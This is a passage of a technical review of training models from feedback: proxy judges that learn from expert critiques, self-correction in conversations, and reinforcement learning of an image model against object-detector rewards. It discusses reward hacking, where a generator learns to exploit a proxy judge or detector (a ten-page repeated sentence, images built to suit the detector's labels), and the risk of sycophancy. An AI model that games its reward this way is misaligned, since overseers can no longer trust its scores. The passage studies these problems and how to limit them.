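They also tried the reverse, giving the proxy the expert's critique but not its score. The proxy reads a story with the critique in its prompt, then writes its own assessment and score. The researchers discard any assessment that mentions the critique and train the proxy to write the rest from the story alone. This applies Song and colleagues' self-distillation idea to the judge. The resulting proxy recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as one that had also seen the expert's deliberation and score. Both of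 these proxies used the smallest batches, so the critique-only proxy had far fewer examples than the one trained only on scores.

The model trained only on scores didn't have the expert's reasons, so it had more opportunity to rely on a coincidence, such as the length of the low-scoring stories. That may be why the critique-trained proxy generalised better to unfamiliar stories.

However, the two proxies differed in more than their feedback. The critique-trained proxy writes out its reasoning before giving a score, while the scores-only proxy gives a score immediately. Some of the robustness could come from this written reasoning, whatever the source of the critiques. A fairer comparison would train a proxy that writes its own assessments but is corrected only on its final score.

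*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind with critiques written by people. Its judges write a critique of two responses and then choose the better one. With only two options, a judge can choose correctly for a bad reason, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. The researchers trained some judges only on whether they chose correctly and also rewarded others when their main criticisms matched a person's. The latter chose more accurately. This supports the view that the content of critiques matters, although the comparison did not test how accurate the judges remain when a generator trains against them.

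### What correlation predicts

Knowing how useful a proxy is before training on it would avoid a lot of wasted computing. Ye and Benton measure how closely the proxy's advantages correlate with the expert's. An output's advantage here is its score minus the average score for the same prompt.

Suppose one training step changes the probability of each output $y$ in proportion to its proxy advantage, so that $\pi(y)$ becomes $\pi(y)\,(1 + \eta A_{\text{proxy}}(y))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The average expert score then changes by

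$$\Delta J = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{proxy}}\,R_{\text{expert}}] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{proxy}}\,A_{\text{expert}}] = \eta\,\rho\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\,\sigma_{\text{expert}}.$$

The second step holds because the proxy advantages average zero, so subtracting the expert's average score doesn't change the result. In the last expression, $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's scores for that prompt, and the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of those scores. If the correlation is positive, a small step that increases the proxy's score also raises the expert's score.

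Take a generator that writes four lighthouse stories equally often.

| Story | Proxy score | Expert score | Probability after a step with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 28.75% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 26.25% |
| C | 60 | 50 | 23.75% |
| D | 50 | 40 | 21.25% |

The correlation is 0.8, and the step raises the average expert score from 55 to 56, although the proxy ranks the best story second.

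The generator might also write a fifth story, once in a thousand attempts, that repeats the same beautiful sentence about the sea for ten pages. The proxy gives it 100 and the expert gives it 0. Because the story is so rare, the correlation between their scores falls only to 0.77. But training makes outputs with high proxy scores more common, and this story has the highest. According to the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, a strong penalty ($\beta = 20$) raises the average proxy score from 65 to 71 and the average expert score from 55 to 59. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 3$), the fifth story makes up three quarters of the output, and the average scores are 95 from the proxy and 15 from the expert.

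A proxy's correlation with the true reward describes the generator's current outputs, and training changes those outputs. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this into their definition of reward hacking, which occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. They prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the starting model's behaviour guarantees an improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

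They also recommend basing the penalty on the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence, $\sum_y (\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, instead of the KL divergence. The $\chi^2$ divergence increases much more when a rare output becomes common. In the example, the fifth story's rise from 0.1% to 75% adds about 5 to the KL divergence and about 560 to the $\chi^2$ divergence. Ye and Benton trained Qwen without a KL penalty and relied on fresh feedback to keep the proxy accurate.

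In their experiments, correlation was a useful but limited guide. Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to larger gains. The correlation fell during training, and fell faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. But the expert's score sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. A gradient-based estimate, which uses the same reasoning as the formula, predicted improvement at most of the points where the expert's score was falling.

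Ye and Benton suspect that this happened because quality can collapse much more suddenly than it improves. In one run, the expert's score fell sharply when the stories became extremely long and began switching between languages. A few hundred stories sampled just before the drop might contain hardly any like that. Similarly, the proxies from different rounds agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original generator's, and differed only after several hundred steps of training. Measuring the correlation precisely also takes around a thousand expert judgements.

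### The stand-in expert

No person judged the stories or plans. The results show that a proxy can learn one language model's standards from relatively few examples, and that a generator can learn to meet them. The study did not test whether readers would enjoy the stories more, and there are reasons to doubt that the expert's scores can indicate this.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked people and a language model to rate 100 stories by people and 100 by language models, without saying which were which. On a five-point scale, people gave the two groups similar average scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27. The model gave every machine-written story a 5. Even among the stories by people, its ratings had a rank correlation with people's ratings of only 0.23 for creativity and almost zero for surprise.

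This judge may have done worse than Opus 4.1 would. Ye and Benton ask for a long critique first and for scores across the full range from 0 to 100, which should separate similar stories better than a five-point scale. But GRPO depends on comparing machine-written stories with each other, and Tutone and colleagues' judge could not do that at all for creativity. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) similarly reports that language models agree well with people about which story-writing system is better, but much less well about individual stories.

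The survey describes a study in which human experts applied the same tests of creative writing and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Opus is far more consistent. A proxy might need many more critiques to learn from a panel of experts who disagree than from Opus, or it might learn the taste of whichever expert wrote the most critiques.

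The reduction in judgements may also be too small for some experts. At ten minutes per story, the 3,000 critiques in the smallest first batch would take one person 500 hours, before any updates. A plan for an experiment would take longer to assess. Ye and Benton tested only these two tasks, and runs on identical training data differed noticeably with the random seed, including in when over-optimisation began. The gap between fine-tuning and rubrics is too large for that variation to explain, but the exact reduction, such as 10 or 20 times fewer judgements, could easily change with another task or another expert.

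## Text revised within a conversation

Training a model on a user's correction also changes what it produces for other users, but most users can't train a model. If they dislike a draft, they type a comment and ask for another. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 159,134 real queries to ChatGPT and found that about 10% asked for some kind of refinement.

The comment becomes part of the model's input but does not change its weights. By the third draft of the lighthouse story, the input also contains both earlier drafts, including the burnt letter, and these can make the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Later sessions do not include the comment unless a program stores it and adds it to their input.

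The comments also depend on what came before them. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) reports that in about half of the conversations studied, part of what the user wanted appeared only in earlier messages. A program that drops old messages to save space can therefore lose part of the request.

### A critic that knows the answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much feedback can improve a model's answers when the critic has the correct answer. A solver model attempts a question. If it fails, GPT-4.1 mini is given the correct answer, the full solution (where the dataset has one) and all the solver's previous attempts, then explains what went wrong without revealing the answer. If the answer appears in the feedback anyway, a filter masks it. The solver tries again with its earlier answers and all the feedback in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

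The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine tasks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. It levelled off below the target, which is the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points short, or roughly five to eight of the 30 problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

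Detailed feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But on multiple-choice questions with four options, where ruling out three options leaves only the correct answer, models often kept returning to the same one or two choices.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude still got wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver didn't incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. Despite its name, the category covers more than resistance, since a model can accept a correct hint about a hard problem and still be unable to solve it. Repeating a rejected multiple-choice answer is therefore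 better evidence of resistance than failing an AIME problem.

The researchers tested several explanations:

- Overconfidence. They measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the first answer, and it didn't predict the final accuracy.
- Familiarity. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a model had met a subject in training, and found no consistent pattern.
- Complexity. Problems that needed more reasoning steps were hardly more resistant to correction.
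- Unusually difficult questions. Different models got stuck on different questions, with little overlap.

Making the sampling more random in each round barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those the solver had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The cause remains unknown.

Vaguer messages help much less. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined questions that small open models kept getting wrong, and tested messages that didn't contain an answer, such as simply asking again. In its replications, none of these messages repaired as many as 15% of the errors, the threshold the researchers had set in advance, although some samples were too small to rule out a higher rate.

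### When the model is its own critic

Researchers call feedback intrinsic when the model generates it without outside information (*More Yap Less Meaning*, 2026). In 2023, early results looked promising for Self-Refine, a method in which models criticise and revise their own outputs. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models were unreliable at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback. According to *AhaPro*'s (2026) summary of that work, the models could even replace correct answers with wrong ones.

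That risk doesn't arise in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, because a program stops the process as soon as the answer is correct. A model working alone doesn't know when to stop. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes work that separates a model's ability to keep correct answers from its ability to fix wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of first answers that are correct, $k$ the share of those that survive revision, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, accuracy afterwards is

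$$p\,k + (1-p)\,c.$$

Suppose a model, when revising, keeps 95% of its correct answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones. If half its first answers are correct, revision raises its accuracy from 50% to 55%. If 80% are correct, revision lowers its accuracy to 79%, because there are more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

Lee and colleagues compared self-critique with outside feedback on 1,000 problems, from mathematics to law and essay questions. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies all of them. The models could revise their first answer up to four times. They either had to find the faults themselves or received feedback on the items they had failed.

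| Model | First answer passes | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

The models' main difficulty seems to have been identifying what to fix. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist, without being told which items it had failed, its final pass rate rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. When models received feedback on only half the items, they fixed those and continued to do poorly on the rest.

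The result is weaker evidence against self-revision than it first appears, because a checklist can include requirements the question never states. A model revising alone therefore has to guess the grader's standards as well as find its own errors. The feedback was also unusually informative. Lee and colleagues derived most checklists from reference answers, so a failed item could reveal part of the answer. That may be why several models came close to a perfect score here, while Jiang and colleagues' solvers, whose critic had to withhold the answer, stopped improving.

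Models need feedback less when faults are easier to spot. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often a revision resolved the issue that the feedback described. On realistic data, a large model resolved 70% of these issues without seeing the feedback and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

Self-correction has improved since 2023, though only slightly in Lee and colleagues' tests. Commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points over the five turns, while most of the other models got slightly worse. Some gains were larger, with Claude Opus 4.1 improving by 7.8 points on law questions and Claude Sonnet 4 successfully correcting its own answers on AIME 2024. Researchers have also begun to train models to correct themselves, for example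 with SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several turns. The 2023 finding no longer holds for every model and task, but as of late 2025 an outside comment still helped far more than another unaided attempt.

### Requests revealed a piece at a time

Users often leave out part of what they want and add it later. The model must then reconsider what it has already written, as it would after a correction, even though it may not have made a mistake. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One example asks how long Jay needs to end up with 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, first asks how long Jay will take and then supplies at most one more fact per message. A model that answers before it is told about the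 melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summarising, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, models performed 39% worse when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. Models that received all the pieces in a single message retained 95% of their original performance, so rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

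Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times. The 90th-percentile score in each set of runs fell by only about 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but they tended to guess at missing details, answer too soon and then rely on their early answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misread the user's intent rather than lack the ability to do the task.

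In one variation, which comes close to correction, the simulated user restated all the pieces in a final message after revealing the last one. Laban and colleagues add in the 2026 version of their paper that the user also told the model in this message that its earlier solutions were wrong. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, up from 59.1% without the final message. It scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one message in a fresh conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap seems to come from having the earlier conversation, with its failed attempts, in the input. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect their requirements into one message and start again.

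Newer models have the same problem to a slightly smaller degree. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, in The Decoder, reports that when Laban's team repeated the experiment, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models retrieve documents didn't remove the effect, although at least one model kept nearly all its single-message performance. Training can reduce the drop. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a form of self-training recovered 75% to 100% of an initial drop of at least 31%, though the smallest model became somewhat worse at following complete instructions.

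Asking a model to change finished work can break parts that were already correct. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. But in *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, GPT-4o did better over several turns than with all the requests in one prompt, perhaps because each step was simpler. All the models in that test still tended to break features they had built earlier.

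Laban and colleagues chose tasks with established scoring methods, and none of them involves creative writing. It is therefore unclear how much worse a lighthouse story would be if the user gave the instructions in pieces.

### Training a model to take correction

If models use feedback poorly because they were never trained to use it, practice should help. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) turned problems with checkable answers into dialogues between a student and a teacher. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but its prompt also contains the reference solution or the results of running the student's code. It has to guide the student without giving the answer away, and automatic checks found that it revealed the solution in only about 0.3% of cases.

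The student model tries the problem, receives a comment and tries again. The dialogue ends with a reward of 1 if a program accepts one of its answers, or 0 if it runs out of turns. Reinforcement learning then changes the student's weights. After training, a user's comments still don't change the weights, but the model has been trained to use comments.

The researchers first trained Gemma 3 12B on competition mathematics. On new problems, its first answers were about as good as those of a copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers. After receiving feedback, it did better than the copy, and its lead grew with each turn. Similarly, when Song and colleagues trained a model over two turns, its use of critiques usually improved more than its first answers.

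They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics. With a teacher's help, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, an applied mathematics test. The table shows some of its scores on tasks outside mathematics. A teacher commented on its answers in the first three tasks, while in the rest it responded only to what happened in the task.

| Task | Before training | Single-answer training | Dialogue training |
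|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Maze navigation | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Aider (editing code) | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Across ten tasks without a teacher, the average gain over the original model was about 5 points, but more than four fifths of it came from three tasks: the mazes, the word grouping and a circuit-decoding task. Performance fell slightly on code editing, the closest of the ten to revising a draft. The skill seems to transfer beyond mathematics, but unevenly.

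Klissarov and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call in-context plasticity, a readiness to change an answer in response to new information. In their examples, the original model repeats a wrong answer word for word after a correction and eventually stops reasoning about the problem, while the trained model reconsiders. These are selected cases, and the two models received different hints because the teacher was responding to different mistakes. The scores are better evidence, and they also suggest that the plateau Jiang and colleagues found isn't entirely a fixed limit on what models can do with feedback.

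In a further experiment, the model learned to predict the teacher's comments as well as to answer. It didn't see the reference solution, so it had to infer from the failed attempt what the teacher would object to. After training, it could criticise and revise its own answers. Klissarov and colleagues report that this greatly improved its self-correction, and that it even outperformed a model receiving comments from a teacher with access to the solution, which is surprising. Better criticism may be only part of the explanation, because learning to predict critiques may also have improved the model's answers, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiments.

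The training could also encourage sycophancy, a possibility that Klissarov and colleagues raise but did not test. The teacher works from the correct solution, so the student rarely has a reason to reject a comment. It might therefore accept a false correction, such as a user's claim that Saturn is the largest planet. The researchers also leave open how a model could turn what it learns in one conversation into lasting knowledge.

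### People revising text with a model

Programs or other models supplied most of the feedback in these experiments, but in Scheurer and colleagues' study of summarising, people wrote the critiques. They usually preferred the summaries that the model had revised once.

In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared requirements (statements of what somebody needs from a system) with versions revised by a language model. Across 130 comparisons, they rated the revised versions higher on all four measures of quality, typically choosing "better" on the scale. In 43% of cases, they said the revision correctly added something they hadn't mentioned. They chose "worse" more often for alignment than for any other measure, so the model's additions and rewording sometimes seem to have moved the text away from what they meant. The participants compared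 only the original and revised versions, so the ratings don't show how quality changes from one round of revision to the next.

The way people work with the model also affects the result. *CoWriter* (2026) tested a tool that takes writers through a structured process and involves them more than the baseline tool did. Eleven participants were more willing to publish the resulting document under their own name, while one favoured the baseline. Outside readers also tended to find the CoWriter documents more fluent and more interesting. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), 30 people wrote with AI agents for a week, with no fixed number of rounds. Its questionnaires measured the tool's usability and support for creativity, not the quality of the text.

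*HLER* (2026) does measure quality after each round, but its reviewer is a model. In 12 runs, an automated system drafted economics papers and revised them in response to the reviewer's comments. The average score rose from 4.8 out of 10 to 5.9 after one revision, and reached 6.3 by the end, usually after two or three rounds. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. The same reviewer requested the changes and scored them, so part of the increase may come from the system doing what the reviewer asked. The small change in novelty is easier to believe, because the reviewer most often asked for extra checks and clearer explanations, which don't give a paper a new idea.

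## Images trained on automatic checks

A program can catch some mistakes in images more easily than it can catch a plot error in a story, such as a burnt letter that reappears. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, or for a bench to the left of a bear, an object detector (a program that finds and labels the things in an image) can check the result. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to reward Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, and raised its score on a standard test from 0.63 to 0.95.

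### Giving each step a probability

GRPO needs a probability for each step, but a flow-matching model follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the image. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly formed image at time $t$, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image), $c$ is the prompt, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The network determines $\mu_\theta$, the point the image would move to without the new noise. This point includes a correction for the noise, so the images at each stage have the same overall distribution as in the original procedure. With 40 steps, the finished images look as good as those from the original procedure.

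Each step is now a draw from a bell curve whose centre depends on the network. Suppose that for one of the numbers describing an image, the centre is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the draw is 0.60. If the finished picture scores well, training moves the centre towards 0.60. Moving it to 0.52 makes the same draw about 20% more likely. The KL penalty is also easy to compute, because at each step it is proportional to the squared distance between the directions that the trained and original networks compute.

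The constant $a$ sets the amount of noise. At 0.1 the model explored too little and the reward rose slowly, while 0.7 worked well. Much larger values ruined the images and training failed. Liu and colleagues also cut the number of steps for generating each training image from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster. The resulting images have blurred details and odd colours, but they are good enough for GRPO, which only compares the 24 images for each prompt with one another.

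Every step in generating an image receives the same reward, just as every token in a story does under ordinary GRPO. In *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a model that rates individual steps to estimate how often this is misleading. Of the steps it rated better, 37% belonged to images with the worse final reward, and of those it rated worse, 44% belonged to images with the better one. These figures are rough because half-formed images are difficult to judge. To avoid judging noisy images directly, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, finished the image from each intermediate stage without adding noise, scored the results, and rewarded each step by how much it changed the score.

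### The detector's rules

The test, GenEval, uses short prompts to cover six skills: drawing one object, drawing two objects, counting, colours, spatial relations, and attribute binding, which means giving each of two objects its own colour. Liu and colleagues generated training prompts from the test's templates and trained the model most on the skills it was originally worst at, with the most training on spatial relations and none on single objects.

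The reward gives partial credit. For counting it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}},$$

so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. In the released code, a bench and a bear in the wrong arrangement also earn 0.75, and a picture that leaves out the bear earns a third.

On GenEval, the model's score rose from 0.50 to 0.95 for counting, from 0.24 to 0.99 for spatial relations, and from 0.52 to 0.86 for attribute binding. Its overall score was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. In a separate experiment, a text-reading program rewarded the model for writing requested words on signs, and accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

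Luo and colleagues applied Flow-GRPO to another image model, FLUX.1 Dev, with CLIP as the reward. CLIP is a general model that scores how well a picture matches its caption. GenEval rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, and spatial relations got slightly worse. The two experiments used different image models and settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the large gains depend on a reward that checks the specific things the test measures.

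### What the original model could already draw

Training on GenEval's rules may have taught the model to arrange objects, or it may have made good arrangements it already produced more frequent. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tested this using the models that Liu and colleagues released. They took the 553 official GenEval prompts, none of which appeared in training, and generated 32 images per prompt with the original model and 32 with the trained one. Both models started from the same 32 samples of noise, or seeds, and added no noise along the way. (Zhang and Liu disclose that an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote and ran the experiments under their direction.)

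In this evaluation, an image counts as correct only if it earns the full reward, which requires exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's official rule usually allows extra objects. Under the stricter rule, the overall score rises from 0.51 to 0.91.

From 32 images, they can estimate pass@k for any $k$ up to 32. If $m$ of the images are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{32-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{32}{k}.$$

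If four of 32 images are correct, for example, eight chosen at random have a 70% chance of including at least one correct image.

Zhang and Liu then look for $k^*$, the smallest number of images from the original model that gives at least as good a chance of success as one image from the trained model. They call a skill sharpened if $k^*$ is at most 32 and training raises pass@32 by no more than 2 percentage points. They call it unlocked if 32 images from the original model give a lower chance of success than one from the trained model, and mixed otherwise. For single prompts, they use the usual definition of unlocking, with a limit of 32 attempts.

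| Skill | Original, one image | Original, 32 images | Trained, one image | Trained, 32 images | $k^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | more than 32 |
| Attribute binding | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |

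The table shows that training made the model more reliable at the first four skills, with one image from the trained model worth 4 to 10 from the original. But the original model could already solve 347 of the 353 prompts for these skills within 32 attempts, so the table can't show whether training would have added abilities that were missing.

The original model never solved 31 of the 100 spatial-relation prompts, including ordinary ones such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The trained model solves all 31, at an average rate of 93%. For attribute binding, the trained model sometimes solves nine of the ten prompts that the original model never solved, but its average success rate on the ten is only 24%. Under the official rule, attribute binding counts as sharpened, because several of the original failures were due only to an extra object.

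Averaged over all the prompts, it takes 31 images from the original model to match one from the trained model. This average is misleading because it isn't close to the figure for any individual skill.

### Choosing instead of training

If training only makes existing successes more frequent, a user could get much the same result by generating several images with the original model and having the detector pick the best. Zhang and Liu estimate how much of the improvement this would recover. For each prompt, they take the lower of the original model's chance of success with $k$ images and the trained model's success rate with one.

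Selecting from eight images recovers only 41% of training's gain on spatial relations, but 90% on the other five skills. Those five skills account for 65% of the total gain, so selection recovers 73% overall. Selection requires generating eight images for every request, whereas training is done once. The comparison holds only for this detector, and both methods can benefit from its error if it accepts a bad image.

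For relations, Zhang and Liu also generated 128 images per prompt with the original model. It solved 89% of the prompts at least once, still less than the trained model's 94% with a single image. However, of the 31 prompts that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, 20 had between one and seven successes with 128 images. The other 11 remained unsolved, and the trained model solved them 92% of the time.

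A relation prompt's success rate after training hardly depends on its rate before, which is better evidence that something other than selection occurred. Relation prompts that the original model solved 0 times in 32 ended at 93%, and those it solved 9 to 16 times ended at 95%. For the other skills, the same two groups ended at 31% and 93%.

For these 31 prompts, the original model drew both objects, once each, in 28% of the 128 images, but arranged them as requested in only 5% of those. When asked for a dog to the right of a tie, it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The trained model arranged the objects correctly in 98% of the images that contained both.

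### Learning from other prompts

As with text, GRPO can reinforce a correct arrangement only if the model generates one. At a 5% success rate, about 29% of groups of 24 images contain none. Rewards within such a group can still differ, because a picture with both objects in the wrong places scores higher than one with an object missing. The model then learns from this group to draw both objects, but not where to put them.

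The added noise doesn't help the model produce more varied images on such prompts, because the network controls only the centre of each bell curve and the developers fix its width. A language model, by contrast, computes the probabilities of all its tokens, so it can learn to vary its answers more.

Zhang and Liu propose that the missing information comes from other prompts. All prompts use the same weights, so an update for one prompt $c$ affects the images for another prompt $c'$. For a particular image $\tau'$, the change in log-probability is approximately

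$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\tau' \mid c') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau' \mid c') \cdot \nabla_\theta J(c),$$

where $J(c)$ is the training objective for the first prompt and $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product is positive when the two prompts call for similar changes to the weights. If the original model usually ignores the words "left of", a success with a bench and a bear can help it pay attention to them when drawing a cup and an umbrella, even if it has never placed those two correctly.

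On this account, unlocking requires a fault that many prompts share, some successes on those prompts, and enough such prompts in the training data. Relations met all three conditions. They made up 41% of the training samples, and the original model got 16% of its attempts at them right.

Some of the original model's successes may have been luck. When it drew both objects, it placed them correctly 21% of the time for both "left of" and "right of". We would expect equal rates if it ignored the direction, though they don't prove that it did. Counting how often it produced the opposite arrangement would be a further test. If the early successes were accidents, training taught the model to connect the words with the layout, rather than just making a weak skill reliable.

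There is good evidence that improvements spread between prompts. Training included no single-object prompts, yet success on them rose from 84% to 98%. But Zhang and Liu did not measure whether relation prompts require similar weight changes, so this part of the explanation is still a hypothesis. Relations also received the most training, so tests on the public models can't separate the effect of a shared fault from the effect of heavy training.

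### The purple bear

A few colour prompts did not improve. For the prompt "a purple bear", the original model drew a purple toy. The detector labels this a teddy bear, which is a different category from "bear", so the picture fails. The original model failed this way 128 times out of 128, and the trained model 32 times out of 32. When Zhang and Liu set the detector to look for a teddy bear instead, all the images they sampled passed.

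Liu and colleagues also released a model trained without the KL penalty, which drew a purple animal that satisfied the detector in all 32 attempts. The penalty had apparently preserved the original interpretation of "bear", because changing it would have moved the model away from its starting point, and practice with other objects gave it no reason to change. It is debatable whether drawing a toy was a failure, since a purple toy is a sensible picture of a purple bear and the model trained without the penalty had learned the detector's way of classifying bears.

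Removing the penalty had other effects that the reward didn't measure. Every image had the same pale background, and different seeds produced nearly identical compositions. For "a white sandwich", the original model succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts, the model trained with the penalty in 27, and the model trained without it in 1. The model trained without the penalty did more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the model trained with it. The two trained models still had almost the same average score (0.91 and 0.92).

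Liu and colleagues found similar damage to image quality. On a separate set of prompts, the original model scored 4.07 on an automatic measure of visual defects (higher is better), the model trained with the penalty scored 4.01, and the one trained without it scored 2.77. Both trained models scored 0.95 on GenEval, so that benchmark alone would not show the difference in quality.

This result seems to conflict with the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where a KL penalty had much the same effect on a language model as stopping early. Liu and colleagues explicitly reject that equivalence for their image model. Training with the penalty took longer but reached the same reward with less damage. This may be because the detector checks objects and colours and ignores almost everything else about a picture, so a penalty can prevent changes to the background or style without lowering the reward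 much. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward was meant to predict the whole judgement, so the penalty may have been less able to prevent changes without lowering the reward.

### Less varied pictures

Even with the KL penalty, the trained model's pictures became more alike. Zhang and Liu compared eight images for each of 200 prompts, using a vision model called DINOv2 to measure how different they were. The average distance between images fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Among correct images alone, it fell nearly as much, from 0.34 to 0.24, so the removal of failed images, which tend to be varied, probably explains only a small part of the drop. For prompts about spatial relations, the trained model often puts the objects on a plain background in almost the same layout every time.

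Liu and colleagues reported no appreciable loss of diversity with the penalty. Their main quality measures score one image at a time, so these measures could not detect whether a set of good images had become repetitive.

*Verbalized Sampling* attributes mode collapse to people's preference for familiar text, but this result shows that an image model can become repetitive without human preferences, since nobody judged these images during training. The detector may still favour simple scenes, because separate objects on a plain background are easy to recognise. Zhang and Liu point out that the training itself also reduces variety when it changes the network so that many seeds lead to the kinds of image that earned a reward.

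### Objects left out of training

Zhang and Liu ran their own training to see when sharpening and unlocking occur. They trained the model on a single graphics processor, using prompts with 60 of GenEval's 80 object types, and kept the other 20 for testing. They used groups of 8 images instead of 24 so that more groups would contain no successful image.

A short training run on all the skills, using 14,000 images, raised the success rate on unseen official prompts from 51% to 56%. For every skill, two tries with the original model were at least as likely to produce a correct image as one try with the trained model. Almost all the gain came on prompts that the original model could already solve.

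A second run trained the model only on spatial relations. The table shows average success on prompts that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts.

| Training images | Both objects used in training (13 prompts) | One or both objects left out (33 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 3% | 2% |
| 44,000 | 14% | 5% |
| 64,000 | 23% | 7% |
| 78,000 | 45% | 13% |
| 95,000 | 41% | 13% |

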